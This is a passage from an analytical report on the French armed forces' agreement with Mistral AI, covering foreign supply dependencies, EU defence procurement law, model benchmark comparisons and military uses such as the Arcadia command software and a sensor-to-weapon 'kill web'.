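| Night of 12 June | Requests fail and half-finished coding jobs stop | No change |
| Monday 15 June | Staff switch to another Claude model; engineers retest their software with it | No change |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns, but only for approved organisations | No change |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | No change |
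| A year later, if the order had stayed and spread to all American models | The ministry has had to find a new supplier and rebuild its tools | The model still runs, but is a year older unless Mistral has delivered a new one |

The first ministry would have lost only a weekend and perhaps a few days of testing, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. That is a nuisance in peacetime, but the order came without warning, and a headquarters could lose far more if such an order arrived on the night of an operation. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, so the ministry's recent reports would have stayed on the company's servers while its staff were locked out.

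An American open-weight model on the second ministry's servers would also have kept running. But a ministry that used a Mistral model through an American cloud could have lost access if Washington had sent the cloud company a similar letter.

### Chips and the computers built around them

Self-hosted models still depend on foreign hardware. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the processors that Mistral uses and very probably those in the ministry's AI supercomputer, Asgard. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. The United States already restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China and could in principle restrict sales to France, although that would take a much more serious dispute between the two countries than any so far.

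Such a ban would harm the ministry gradually. Installed machines would keep working, because chips on an isolated network can run without Nvidia's authorization for each calculation. But spare parts might run short within months, and the ministry could not buy processors to run an extra copy of a model on another classified network. After three to five years, its machines would be badly outdated. A blockade of Taiwan would have much the same effect and would also affect American buyers.

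Europe also has technology it could withhold in return. ASML, the Dutch company that invested in Mistral in 2025, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Cédric O said Europe should defend two technologies with all its strength, ASML's machines and 5G equipment. He pointed out that even American military communications pass through base stations from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. But France could not use the threat of withholding ASML's machines on its own, because the Dutch government controls their export and they contain American parts.

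Asgard also depends on Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American company that supplied the machine jointly with Orange. The company could refuse to deliver replacement boards or updates to the basic software that controls them. The French staff who maintain the computer could probably keep it running for months, with fewer working processors as parts failed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is easier to replace than Nvidia. The French manufacturer Bull, for example, supplied the German supercomputer JUPITER, though with Nvidia chips.

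Ordinary office software could cause trouble sooner. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) found that French administrations depend on three American companies: Microsoft for operating systems and office programs, Oracle for databases, and VMware for software that divides one server into several virtual ones. It treats the interruption of updates as a separate vulnerability. Programs keep running without updates, but attackers go on finding flaws that nobody repairs, which can make a connected network unsafe within weeks. If security staff had to disconnect officers' computers as a result, the officers could not use a Mistral assistant on them.

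The gendarmerie, which has military status, shows that the state can reduce this dependence. It moved to free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations, according to Theatrum Belli.

### Data centres and the Microsoft agreement

The ministry can run models on its own machines without Mistral's data centres. Mistral uses those centres to train its next models and to earn money from customers who don't host models themselves, and it needs them for both. Mensch told MPs that the company had a 25-megawatt cluster in Sweden, planned an 80-megawatt centre in France for 2027, and was aiming for a gigawatt by 2029. Mistral buys and connects the servers, while partners provide the buildings, transformers and cooling.

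He estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. The €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) that Mistral raised in September would cover roughly 7% of that. The company therefore needs more outside funding, and much of the available money is American.

Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft agreed on 21 July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft also added Mistral Medium 3.5 and the text-recognition model OCR 4 to its platforms. Microsoft was already a shareholder in Mistral and took no new stake. Mensch declined to give details of the terms.

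Microsoft is mainly a customer in this arrangement, so it cannot switch off Mistral's machines, but it could withhold its payments. If Mistral had built or borrowed in expectation of that income, it might have to cut its research, and the French forces would get weaker new models than expected a year or two later. Mistral also can't use the capacity that Microsoft uses for training. Outsiders cannot tell how serious either risk is without knowing the length of the agreement or Microsoft's share of the machines.

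Five weeks after the Anthropic order, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the partnership with Mistral would provide "continuous and assured access". His promise is most convincing for open models that customers run in their own buildings using Azure Local, Microsoft's software for private data centres. In a press release carried by AAP, the companies offered options up to "fully disconnected environments", and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA* named defence among the sectors suited to this approach. A defence ministry that chose Azure Local would run a French model on American software and rely on Microsoft for updates. Neither company has said that the French ministry uses Azure Local.

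Another future supplier is Campus IA, a data centre project at Fouju, south-east of Paris. An MP told the hearing that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had put €35 billion into the project and that Nvidia was a partner. Mensch described Mistral's stake as tiny and said the company would rent part of the site, while American cloud companies would use another part. A foreign landlord could raise the rent or refuse to renew the lease. Mistral would have time to move, but new sites take years to build.

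Electricity could become scarce before then. Mensch warned that American companies had the money to take up France's spare power within two years. In a leaflet on the inquiry's findings, its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, said that only 9% of energy capacity was destined for European companies. In August, Mistral (2026) described one response, "European Compute Units", which pool long-term commitments from companies so that builders know the capacity will have buyers.

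### Training, weights and engineers

Mensch said that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France, on the country's largest computing cluster. Mistral Large 4, released in October, took 4,000 Nvidia processors about two months to train, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). By Mensch's rule of thumb of two kilowatts per processor, that run would have needed about 8 megawatts, a third of the Swedish site's capacity. If deliveries of new chips stopped, Mistral could probably still train another model of the same size, but it would fall behind competitors who kept receiving chips, and customers would notice the difference after about a year.

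The agreement reduces dependence on foreign suppliers most for the model weights, because Mistral, which supplies them, is a company under French law. No foreign government can recall a copy that the ministry has installed, and the US government would have no easy way to stop Mistral from supplying the next version, except by targeting the hardware or the people who make it.

Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May, and a foreign company could hire them away. Mensch told MPs that talented people would leave Europe if they had no large innovative firms to join there. Losing the few engineers who have clearance and know the ministry's systems would cause problems within weeks, because replacements need a security check before starting. The effects of losing researchers would take longer to appear.

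Governments can also restrict engineers directly. The June order locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of models they had helped to build. In 2022, American export rules led some US citizens to leave Chinese chip companies. Mistral has not published how many Americans it employs.

### Who owns Mistral

In his July question about where the civil service assistant would run, Valentin also objected that the main investors in Mistral, France's supposed champion of sovereignty, were not European. He gave no shareholding figures. His claim is hard to check because Mistral has not published a full list of its shareholders and their stakes, and the founders' stakes are not public. At least one large shareholder, ASML, is Dutch.

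Mensch told the inquiry that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the company. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* misreported this as less than 30% foreign capital. The two measures differ because some foreign shareholders, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, are not venture capital firms.

The September funding round, led by Samsung, made the ownership more international. The co-leads were PSG Equity, an American firm, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, identifies as the European Commission's. Mistral AI also listed the state of Luxembourg, whose army it supplies, and funds managed by BlackRock among the new investors. The round's investors together bought at most about 14% of the company (€3 billion out of €21 billion), so Samsung bought less than that.

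Cédric O argued that a company can take foreign money without coming under foreign control. He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta with a minority of its shares because his shares carry extra votes. It isn't public whether Mistral's founders have a similar arrangement.

Shareholders cannot stop a model that already runs on a military network, but they could refuse to invest in Mistral's next funding round. At the company's rate of spending, that would hurt it within a year or two. Mensch gave a research budget of €1 billion for 2026, equal to his revenue target. Shareholders could also press for a sale. If Mistral had an American owner, an order like the one in June could more easily be applied to its future models, and the ministry would have to decide whether to keep allowing the company's engineers into its secure rooms.

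Mensch told MPs that Mistral refuses takeover offers and intends to list on a stock exchange eventually. French law already requires a non-European buyer to get the economy minister's approval before taking control of a company in a sensitive field such as AI. The inquiry also wanted the state to hold a golden share in Mistral, which would let it veto certain decisions. That would protect the ministry better than a promise from the chief executive, but it would not compel anyone to invest in the company.

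### How Mistral's models compare with their rivals

Independence from foreign suppliers would be of little use if Mistral's models performed poorly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several tests into one index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general questions. The firm published a new version on 27 October that gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers cannot train their models on them.

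| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet released | 46 |
| Best models with released weights | China | Open | About 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Due at the end of October | 25 |

The last two scores come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated news summary, so they are less certain than the others. Large 4 had 38 points on the previous version of the index. Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) called it the best model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from four Chinese companies. The change of tests lowered the scores of a dozen open or soon-to-be-open models by 12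 to 16 points, while Claude stayed at 58. Part of the earlier scores may therefore have come from familiarity with public test questions.

Mistral presented Large 4 as the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Large 4 ties with Meta's Muse Spark Open on the new index.

Large 4 is 33 points behind the leader, a closed model. The best open-weight model is about 26 points behind, so a ministry that insists on open weights accepts at least that gap whichever country it buys from. Choosing Mistral over the strongest Chinese open models widens the gap by about 7 points. A French general would probably consider that a small sacrifice to avoid running Chinese weights in a headquarters.

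### What the gap costs an army

Using a weaker model matters most in long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a stronger model gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and a weaker one 93%. On a single step, such as translating a paragraph, the weaker model fails five more times in a hundred. In a job of ten steps, each depending on the one before, the stronger model finishes without a mistake 82% of the time and the weaker one 48%. The same effect applies to agents that search several databases, compare the results and then draft a plan. An army with the weaker model needs more people to check the agent's work, or has to give it shorter jobs.

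Coding and science make up half of the index, but many staff tasks are short, such as condensing a letter, translating a manual or summarising a meeting. A model that is better at physics research helps little with these. The civil service trial supports this, since most testers found a Mistral assistant useful despite its limits. Mistral argues more broadly that governments now care more about control than about who has the most powerful model. Mistral has a motive to say so, given its scores, but it is largely right about everyday paperwork.

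The argument is much weaker for cyber defence, where an enemy with a better model may find a flaw that one's own model missed. Large 4 does relatively well in this area, scoring 50 points on Artificial Analysis's separate cyber index, according to 商傳媒, level with a Chinese model from the GLM family. In May, Mensch had testified that Mistral's models could already find every vulnerability publicly credited to Mythos. He cited no test, and confirming a known flaw is usually easier than discovering it among millions of lines of code.

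The French army can't send its most secret code to an American company for Mythos to check, but it can test both models on unclassified software and count the flaws that Mythos finds and Mistral's model misses. If there are many, the army will need more human reviewers for its secret code until Mistral catches up.

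## June to November 2026: new rules for buying defence AI

Public buyers in the European Union normally have to advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them. Published accounts of the Mistral agreement mention no competition and don't give the ministry's legal basis for choosing the company. Six months after notifying the agreement, the ministry claimed more freedom to buy AI without the usual procedures. By November its arms procurement directorate, the DGA, was also revising its contract clauses to take account of AI.

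### How the ministry could lawfully choose Mistral

Most European rules on defence contracts come from a 2009 directive, which France has written into its public procurement code. A buyer that concludes a framework agreement under the directive has 48 days to send a notice of the result to the EU's register of tenders. Army Recognition reported that the Mistral agreement was notified on 16 December 2025, which would have given the ministry until 2 February 2026. Web searches turn up no notice, but one may exist, because search engines index the European and French official journals only in part. The ministry also may not have had to publish one, since some defence contracts fall outside the directive.

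The ministry could have held a competition. For another defence framework agreement, advertised in TED, the DGA planned to negotiate with the candidates and pick a single winner.

It could also have contracted directly with Mistral as the only possible supplier. The ministry's aircraft maintenance service did this with Airbus Helicopters for spare parts, in a framework agreement worth up to €201.25 million. In its TED notice, the service cited technical reasons and the manufacturer's exclusive rights. Whether the same argument applied to Mistral would depend on how the ministry worded its need. Only Mistral can license the weights of its proprietary models, but several companies can install a language model on a customer's machines.

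Finally, the ministry could have relied on an exemption. For example, the directive does not apply to contracts for intelligence activities, or where its procedures would force a state to reveal information against its essential security interests. Article 346 of the EU treaty is a broader exemption. The minister's decision of June 2026 came too late to justify the Mistral award, but a state can invoke Article 346 for a single contract without a general declaration.

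Public sources don't show which of these routes the ministry took. Even a direct award doesn't have to be secret. The helicopter notice, for example, states the maximum value and where competitors can ask about a legal challenge.

### The decision of 19 June 2026

Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, announced on 19 June that France was making defence AI an essential security interest. She was in Bruz to inaugurate AMIAD's new building. The programme in her ministry's *Note aux rédactions* included a demonstration for journalists of Pendragon, the army's robot unit project, half an hour before the ceremony.

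The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the press release issued that day, argues that the forces need to buy quickly, obtain the latest technology and use suppliers they trust, and that ordinary procedures often fail to meet all three needs at once. The ministry wants to be ready for a possible major war by 2030. Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The ministry also wrote that it must control "les dépendances auxquelles il consent" (the dependencies it consents to), so it accepts that some will remain. Mensch had made a similar point to MPs a month earlier.

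The press release says that the new status activates exceptional purchasing mechanisms under European law. It cites no decree or treaty article, but "essential interests of security" is the language of Article 346.

### Article 346 and the courts

Under Article 346, a state may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. Those measures must not distort competition in products without a specifically military purpose. The arms provision applies to a list of equipment that governments drew up in 1958, which includes electronic equipment for military use.

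The words "it considers" give governments considerable discretion, but the Court of Justice of the European Union checks how they use it. A government has to prove that its measure is proportionate, meaning that it protects the security interest and goes no further than necessary. Austria failed to prove this in 2018, in a case about passports and identity cards that it had ordered directly from one printing company. The court accepted that the documents were sensitive, but found that Austria had not shown that a competition with strict confidentiality requirements would have put its security at risk.

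Two earlier judgments deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. In 2008 the court ruled against Italy for buying Agusta helicopters without competition for its police, fire service and other civilian bodies. Italy argued that the aircraft could also serve military purposes, but the judges held that an uncertain military use was not enough. In *InsTiimi*, in 2012, they considered a turntable that the Finnish military had bought for electromagnetic measurements. They ruled that where similar equipment exists for civilian customers, a product qualifies only if its maker specially designed or substantially modified it for military purposes.

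Mistral's standard assistant would probably fail that test, since banks and carmakers can buy the same product. A model fine-tuned on sonar reports and built into a warship's combat system would be much more likely to pass. It is hard to say how much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, because the judges were thinking of a machine.

France would also have to explain why the ordinary defence rules were inadequate. Santopinto (2026) points out in *Vers la réforme de la directive 2009/81/CE sur les marchés publics* that the directive already lets buyers demand guarantees on secrecy and supply. Companies from outside the EU may find these harder to meet if their country's export licences or extraterritorial laws could affect the contract. The ministry could therefore hold a competition and require bidders to show that no foreign government could block delivery. Few American developers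 could have promised that in June 2026, a week after Washington's order against Anthropic.

The risk of losing in court is small in practice. Santopinto, a researcher at the French institute IRIS, notes that the European Commission has never completed an infringement case under the defence directive, and that companies have brought relatively few challenges. The Austrian and Italian cases came under the rules for civilian contracts. Two days before Vautrin's announcement, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated that governments still made about 80% of their defence purchases by direct award. Santopinto thinks the real figure may be slightly lower. The policy France openly declared for AI therefore resembles how most European governments already buy weapons.

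### What counts as defence AI

The ministry defines defence AI as AI integrated into systems "permettant l'emploi ou la suppression de la force" (that allow the use or suppression of force). It does not explain "suppression", which might mean jamming an enemy's radio or shooting down an incoming drone.

The software that predicts a drone's path for an anti-aircraft gun clearly meets this definition, but many of Mistral's products may not. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, lists drafting arms contracts among the uses of the partnership, alongside planning naval missions and Pendragon. A DGA official might ask an assistant to write the delivery and penalty clauses for an order of artillery shells. The text concerns weapons, but the assistant is part of an office program that cannot fire or stop anything, and a town hall could use the same product to write a contract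 for school desks.

In a second case, a mechanic asks an assistant on the ministry's internal network how to replace a howitzer's recoil brake. The answer helps keep the gun in service, but the assistant is not part of the gun. If the manufacturer built the same model into the howitzer's computer, which can prevent the gun from firing when it detects a fault, the model would probably fall within the definition.

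The same model can therefore count as defence AI in one order and ordinary software in the next. A framework agreement as broad as Mistral's probably covers both, so the ministry would have to justify any exemption based on what it was buying. Vautrin went further than the definition when she called the decision crucial for cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of forces, since much of that work involves no system that uses force. If AMIAD follows her speech, it can treat most of the ministry's AI as an essential security interest, but its weakest claims would resemble the one Italy made for its helicopters.

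### From months to weeks

Vautrin promised that, where necessary, purchases would take weeks instead of months. Fixed legal periods cause part of the delay. In a negotiated defence procedure, companies normally have at least 37 days to ask to take part, or 30 if the buyer sends the notice electronically. The buyer must also wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing. If the companies take a month to write their offers and the ministry negotiates for another month, the process takes about 100 days. A buyer that negotiates with one company from the start might sign within four or five weeks.

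A buyer could save some of this time without invoking Article 346. In an urgent case, the directive lets the buyer cut the first period to ten days, which would reduce the total in the example to about 80 days.

The change makes little difference to purchases from Mistral, because the ministry can already buy from the company under the framework agreement. A start-up that has never sold to the ministry stands to gain more. The change does not speed up security approval for either company, so software that the ministry buys in four weeks can still wait months for permission to run on a classified network.

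The ministry gave AMIAD the job of carrying out the decision. In the press release, the ministry promised "innovative" arrangements over the following months but did not describe them. The Ministère des Armées' *Acheteur marchés publics F/H*, an advertisement for an AMIAD buyer to start in January 2027, shows that the agency also orders through ministry-wide contracts and central purchasing bodies. Applicants must know the part of the procurement code on defence and security contracts, so AMIAD evidently expects to keep using the ordinary rules for some purchases.

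Buyers also have reason to be cautious because, under French law, an official who breaks procurement rules to give a company an unjustified advantage risks two years in prison and a €200,000 fine. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, has suggested adapting this criminal liability for defence purchases, letting the forces spend more directly, and making it easier to use innovation partnerships, which are contracts for both developing and buying a product. A ministerial decision may reassure buyers, but it would not protect an official who used the exemption for a product that plainly had no military purpose.

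### The DGA's contract clauses

Buying software faster helps little if it can't connect to the equipment the forces already own. In the autumn the DGA began a sweeping review of its contract clauses to impose open architectures, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). It wants systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) credits Patrick Pailloux, the head of the DGA, with driving the review.

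An open architecture is a design that lets other companies add or replace parts through documented connections. Suppose a start-up has written a program that recognises vehicles in images from an armoured vehicle's sight. The start-up needs to know the format of the images, how to send the program's results to the crew's screen, and how much computing power the program may use. If only the vehicle's manufacturer has this information, the army has to pay the manufacturer to install the program or buy its own version instead.

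A useful clause would require the manufacturer to document these connections and let the ministry share the documents with other suppliers. It would also have to stop the manufacturer from cancelling the warranty because another supplier's software is installed, and settle who is responsible if that software makes the sight freeze. Manufacturers will charge for this work, and each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. Both drawbacks are probably worth accepting for equipment that will last 30 years, since its first AI software may be out of date after two.

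New clauses apply to new contracts, so the DGA would have to renegotiate older ones to open up existing equipment. Its December 2025 framework agreement with Airbus follows the traditional approach, in which the company that delivered a system also supplies the AI for it. That makes sense where no other company knows the software well enough. With open connections, the DGA could ask for competing offers.

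Mistral could gain from the review by selling models for other manufacturers' equipment. The same connections would also make Mistral easier to replace.

### Newcomers, competition and dependence on one supplier

Vautrin argued that simpler purchasing would bring in promising start-ups. Past direct awards give some reason to doubt this, because Santopinto found that the largest EU states bypassed the directive partly to protect their national industrial champions. If a contract is not advertised, a small company may never learn that the ministry wants what it makes, while a large supplier with staff in the ministry's offices every week probably will.

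Kubilius wants European countries to reduce the dominance of the big arms groups and open contracts to smaller firms. The groups reply that they are often better customers for small defence companies than governments are. *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026), published by the French institute Ifri, argues for combining the robustness of large groups with the agility of young companies under explicit rules. Open architectures could help achieve this in France, provided the DGA enforces them against its largest suppliers.

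Newcomers can also win under published procedures. Harmattan AI, a young Paris company, won a framework agreement for which the buyer allotted 20 points to a demonstration and 10 to an operational score. The Publications Office of the EU lists an estimated value of €8 million and a final value of €4.57 million, about 43% less. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since the estimate could have been too high. Taxpayers can see both figures for this agreement, but neither for Mistral's.

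If an enemy starts using a new kind of drone, French troops may need detection software within weeks, and people could die while the ministry runs a three-month competition. An office assistant for 50,000 staff is less urgent, so the ministry can hold a competition and compare Mistral's price and quality with those of other suppliers. If the ministry keeps to its narrow definition, the exemption would mostly cover urgent military purchases.

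AMIAD could also limit a direct award to a first contract of six or twelve months, then advertise the larger order. It could publish the supplier's name and the price afterwards where neither reveals a military capability. An annual count of direct awards, including the share that went to companies new to the ministry, would let MPs check Vautrin's claim about start-ups without revealing what any weapon can do.

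EU law may change as well. The Commission wants to revise the 2009 directive, and France is pressing for a preference for European products. Two EU defence programmes count equipment as European if at least 65% of its value comes from European components. A server running a Mistral model could fail that test because of its American processors. Santopinto proposes judging equipment instead by who owns its intellectual property or controls its design, which would suit Mistral's models. In 2025, most EU governments refused to add a European preference to a smaller reform and left the dispute for the main revision.

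Even with a preference for European suppliers, the ministry could still become tied to one of them. Staff get used to one assistant and engineers build tools around its model, so after three years a competitor has to offer a better product and cover the cost of switching. The ministry can keep that cost down by owning its fine-tuning examples, its test questions and the software that connects the model to its documents. It could then train and test another company's model in the same way before the Mistral agreement ends in December 2028.

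## 2026: what the models are used for, from office work to command software

On 31 October 2026 Thierry published an interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's deputy director for technology. The article's summary lists three uses of the ministry's partnership with Mistral: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, the army's robot unit. This is the most specific public list of uses, but "partnership" could mean the framework agreement, the March 2025 memorandum or both.

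The army also has Berthier, a language model for staff officers, and Arcadia, command software that it is developing with Mistral and other companies. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said that any of these projects falls under the framework agreement.

| Use | Mistral's part | Does the framework agreement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting arms contracts | Named as a use of the partnership | Probably, since it is ordinary office work |
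| Planning naval missions | Named as a use of the partnership | Possibly |
| Pendragon | Named, but the role is unclear | Possibly, but it may be joint research |
| Berthier | Unknown | Unknown |
| Arcadia | One of four companies involved | Unknown; the first test came before the agreement |
| GenIAl | Unknown | Not at first, since it opened about a year earlier |

GenIAl, the ministry's own assistant, already handles much of the office work the forces might want Mistral for. Bibliothèque des initiatives (2025), a state catalogue of civil service projects, notes that staffs and directorates have to reorganise their work around such tools so that specialists can spend more time on difficult tasks. The ministry has not named the model behind GenIAl, so the assistant's use is not evidence that the forces use Mistral.

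### Arms contracts and naval missions

Arms contracts contain a lot of standard text. The DGA keeps a collection of template clauses, so a good drafting tool would look up the current clause and use the language model to adapt it to the purchase.

The quality of the draft then depends on what else is in the index. A framework agreement signed in 2019 may have no maximum amount, which was lawful before the European court's 2021 ruling. If the search returns that contract first, the model may leave the maximum out of the new one, and the draft will still read well. The DGA can prevent this by removing old contracts from the index, but lawyers still have to read the draft.

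In the small civil service experiment, officials with a Mistral model finished a summary five minutes faster. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the time saved, but it is weak evidence about arms contracts, where lawyers may spend longer checking a clause than writing it.

Planning a naval mission is harder for a language model because the tasks have to fit the time available. Suppose a frigate has 48 hours to inspect three sites along a route of 360 nautical miles. At 15 knots, it spends 24 hours sailing, and six hours at each site bring the total to 42. An eight-hour refuelling stop would raise the total to 50 hours, two more than the ship has. A language model could miss the overrun and still write a convincing timetable.

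Engineers usually give such problems to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying every rule they set. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, an article about an industry report on AI in land warfare, describes a French example, Safran's ORTAC. This tool plans manoeuvres with constraint programming and neuro-symbolic techniques, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. Safran employees helped write the report, which urges the forces to use more AI, so it is weaker evidence of ORTAC's performance than of its design.

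A navy could combine the two kinds of software. The language model would extract times and distances from the orders, port rules and warnings to shipping. The solver would calculate the timetable, and the language model would write it up. An officer would need to check the extracted numbers, because the solver will produce a wrong plan if it starts with the wrong fuel limit. Thierry's summary does not explain which part of naval planning Mistral's models handle.

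### Pendragon

The summary's verb for Pendragon is the French *piloter*, which can mean steering a machine or managing a project. Mistral's models might therefore help control the robots, or help the project team with its plans and reports.

Controlling the robots would fit the joint robotics research that the Ministère des Armées and Mistral AI have described. Neither named the robot unit, Pendragon, so Thierry's article is the clearest public link between it and the company. If the work on controlling the robots is joint research, it may have its own contract.

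A language model could plausibly turn an operator's words into instructions that other software can follow. The operator might write, "Search the wood east of the farm and report any vehicles." The model would produce a short structured order containing an area, a task and a list of robots. Conventional software would then divide the wood into strips and plan each robot's route, while image-recognition programs on the robots looked for vehicles. The language model could run in a command vehicle, so the robots would not have to carry the processors it needs.

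If the model selected the wood west of the farm, the robots would go to the wrong place even if everything else worked perfectly. The software should therefore draw the area on the operator's map and wait for the operator to confirm it, which takes a few seconds. If the robots carry weapons, French rules on autonomy also require a commander to set the limits of the mission.

The ministry has not published any figures on how well the robots perform, with or without a language model.

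### Berthier

*France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French Army has developed its own large language model for staff officers. The army named it after Louis-Alexandre Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, who turned the emperor's intentions into written orders.

It isn't clear which model Berthier is built on. An army might call a model its own after training it from scratch, fine-tuning somebody else's or connecting an existing one to military documents. The ministry is very unlikely to have trained one from scratch, given how little computing power it had in early 2025.

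Berthier is therefore probably an adapted open-weight model. Mistral is an obvious candidate for the supplier of the base model because it is French and AMIAD's partner, but DINUM's engineers used Meta's Llama for early versions of Albert, and the army could have done the same. Even if Berthier contains Mistral's weights, the framework agreement may not cover it, because the army can use the company's Apache-licensed models without a contract. The army has a good reason to keep the name of the base model secret, since an enemy who knew it could practise attacks on a copy.

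French staff officers prepare tactical orders by a set method called MEDOT. Thales' *L'IA pour les centres de commandements & contrôle* (2026) explains that command software supports such a method, which starts from the effect the force has to achieve. An effect might be to keep the enemy off the north bank until Thursday night, and sending the engineers to the bridge is a task that may help to achieve it. Officers work out several courses of action, compare them and write up the chosen one as an order, with annexes on matters such as artillery and supply.

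A language model could draft the annexes and compare them with the main order. If the order sends an engineer company to a bridge at six in the morning and an annex puts the same company 40 kilometres away at that time, the model may detect the conflict, but it may also miss it, so someone still has to read both documents. The army has not published any test of how often Berthier detects such mistakes or whether officers finish their orders sooner with it.

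### What Arcadia does

French doctrine, which Thales quotes, treats command as the responsibility and authority to assess a situation, plan, give orders, direct their execution and evaluate the results. Control is the part of command that covers execution and evaluation. Arcadia is meant to help headquarters with all of these tasks.

Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) describes a future war in which forces process millions of pieces of data a minute. It quotes the chief of the defence staff as arguing that mastery of data will be central to sovereignty and that France cannot leave it to China or the United States.

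The ministry has not published Arcadia's design. Command software of this type generally works as follows.

1. It collects reports from drones, radars, satellites and patrols, and converts them to a common format with a time, a place, a source and a classification.
2. It estimates which reports describe the same thing. Suppose a drone sees three tanks at 10:00 and a patrol sees three tanks five kilometres away at 10:20. Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour could cover ten kilometres in that time, so there may be only three tanks and not six.
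3. It displays the result on a shared map, with each user seeing only what their clearance allows.
4. Staff officers search the data, compare courses of action and draft orders for the commander to approve.
5. As units carry out the orders, their reports update the map.

Language models are useful for reading reports in ordinary prose, answering officers' questions and drafting orders. An officer might ask which bridges within 20 kilometres can carry a Leclerc tank, which weighs about 57 tonnes. The model would translate the question into a database search with a maximum distance and a minimum load capacity. If the search did not exclude destroyed bridges, the list would be wrong even though every entry in the database was correct. Showing the search conditions beside the answer would help the officer spot the omission. Tracking vehicles and calculating where a shell will land are jobs for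 other kinds of software.

Arcadia builds on the ministry's Artemis programme, according to Ruitenberg. Arcadia can therefore draw on existing work, but Artemis started slowly, and Arcadia could face delays too.

### Who builds it

At a briefing on 4 June 2026, General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said the French were developing Arcadia with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. The army has been working on possible uses internally and with these companies. The public does not know which company builds which part.

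Their other products suggest what each company might contribute. Mistral would most naturally supply the language models. Safran.AI makes software that finds aircraft, ships and vehicles in satellite images. Thales supplies the army's artillery control system. Airbus has its own framework contract with the DGA to add AI to systems it has already delivered, including information and communication systems, according to Joint Forces News' *Airbus French Armed Forces AI Integration* (2025). The contract announcement does not mention Arcadia.

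The armed forces want to open the programme to competition, so the companies that helped with the early versions may not win the later contracts. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions from France's anti-Palantir* (2026) reports that Thales developed its own candidate in five months and intends to compete for each layer of the platform. Thales's rivals include Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, and ChapsVision, the French company due to replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence service.

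A "layer" might be the data storage, the AI models, the applications that officers use or the connections between them. If one company supplied them all, the army could make them work together more easily but would find that company much harder to replace. The DGA's push for open architectures favours dividing the work among several companies. Mistral has inside knowledge of the project, but an open architecture would also let the army replace Mistral's language model with another.

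### The kill web

Arcadia will include a "kill web" that connects sensors to weapons, according to *France prepares Ukraine-inspired 'kill web' for battlefield awareness* (Ruitenberg, 2026). General Olivier Coquet, who heads the army's technical section, told reporters on 14 June that the army would first build it around Atlas, Thales's artillery system. The army then wants to extend it to dynamic targeting, which means attacking unplanned targets that appear during an operation.

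In a traditional kill chain, a drone operator reports a target to a unit headquarters, which passes it to an artillery headquarters, which chooses a battery. If one link fails, the report stops there. In a web, any connected sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, so four drones and three batteries can form up to twelve pairs. Ukraine's Delta system, which France is using as a template for the project, connects drones, satellites, artillery and headquarters in this way. France had already explored the idea with Scorpion, its programme of digitally connected armoured vehicles.

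The web is meant to shorten the time between sighting a target and firing at it. As a hypothetical example, suppose it cuts that time from eight minutes to three. A lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would then move 1.5 kilometres before the gunners fire instead of four, and they would have a much better chance of hitting it. The army has not published any actual times.

Nothing published shows that Mistral's models have any role in the kill web. Choosing which battery fires is mostly a calculation based on range, ammunition and the position of friendly troops, and does not need a language model. A language model could summarise reports about a target, but it would also add a possible source of error when officers had less time to check.

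Coquet described Arcadia as a combination of several programmes. At the same briefing General Philippe de Montenon, who commands the army's land forces and operations, said it was meant to make allied command systems work together. Ten days earlier, Justel had described it as the French response to Maven. The three descriptions are compatible, but they make progress hard to judge, because the army could put the kill web into use while other parts of Arcadia were still being developed.

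### Three exercises and no published results

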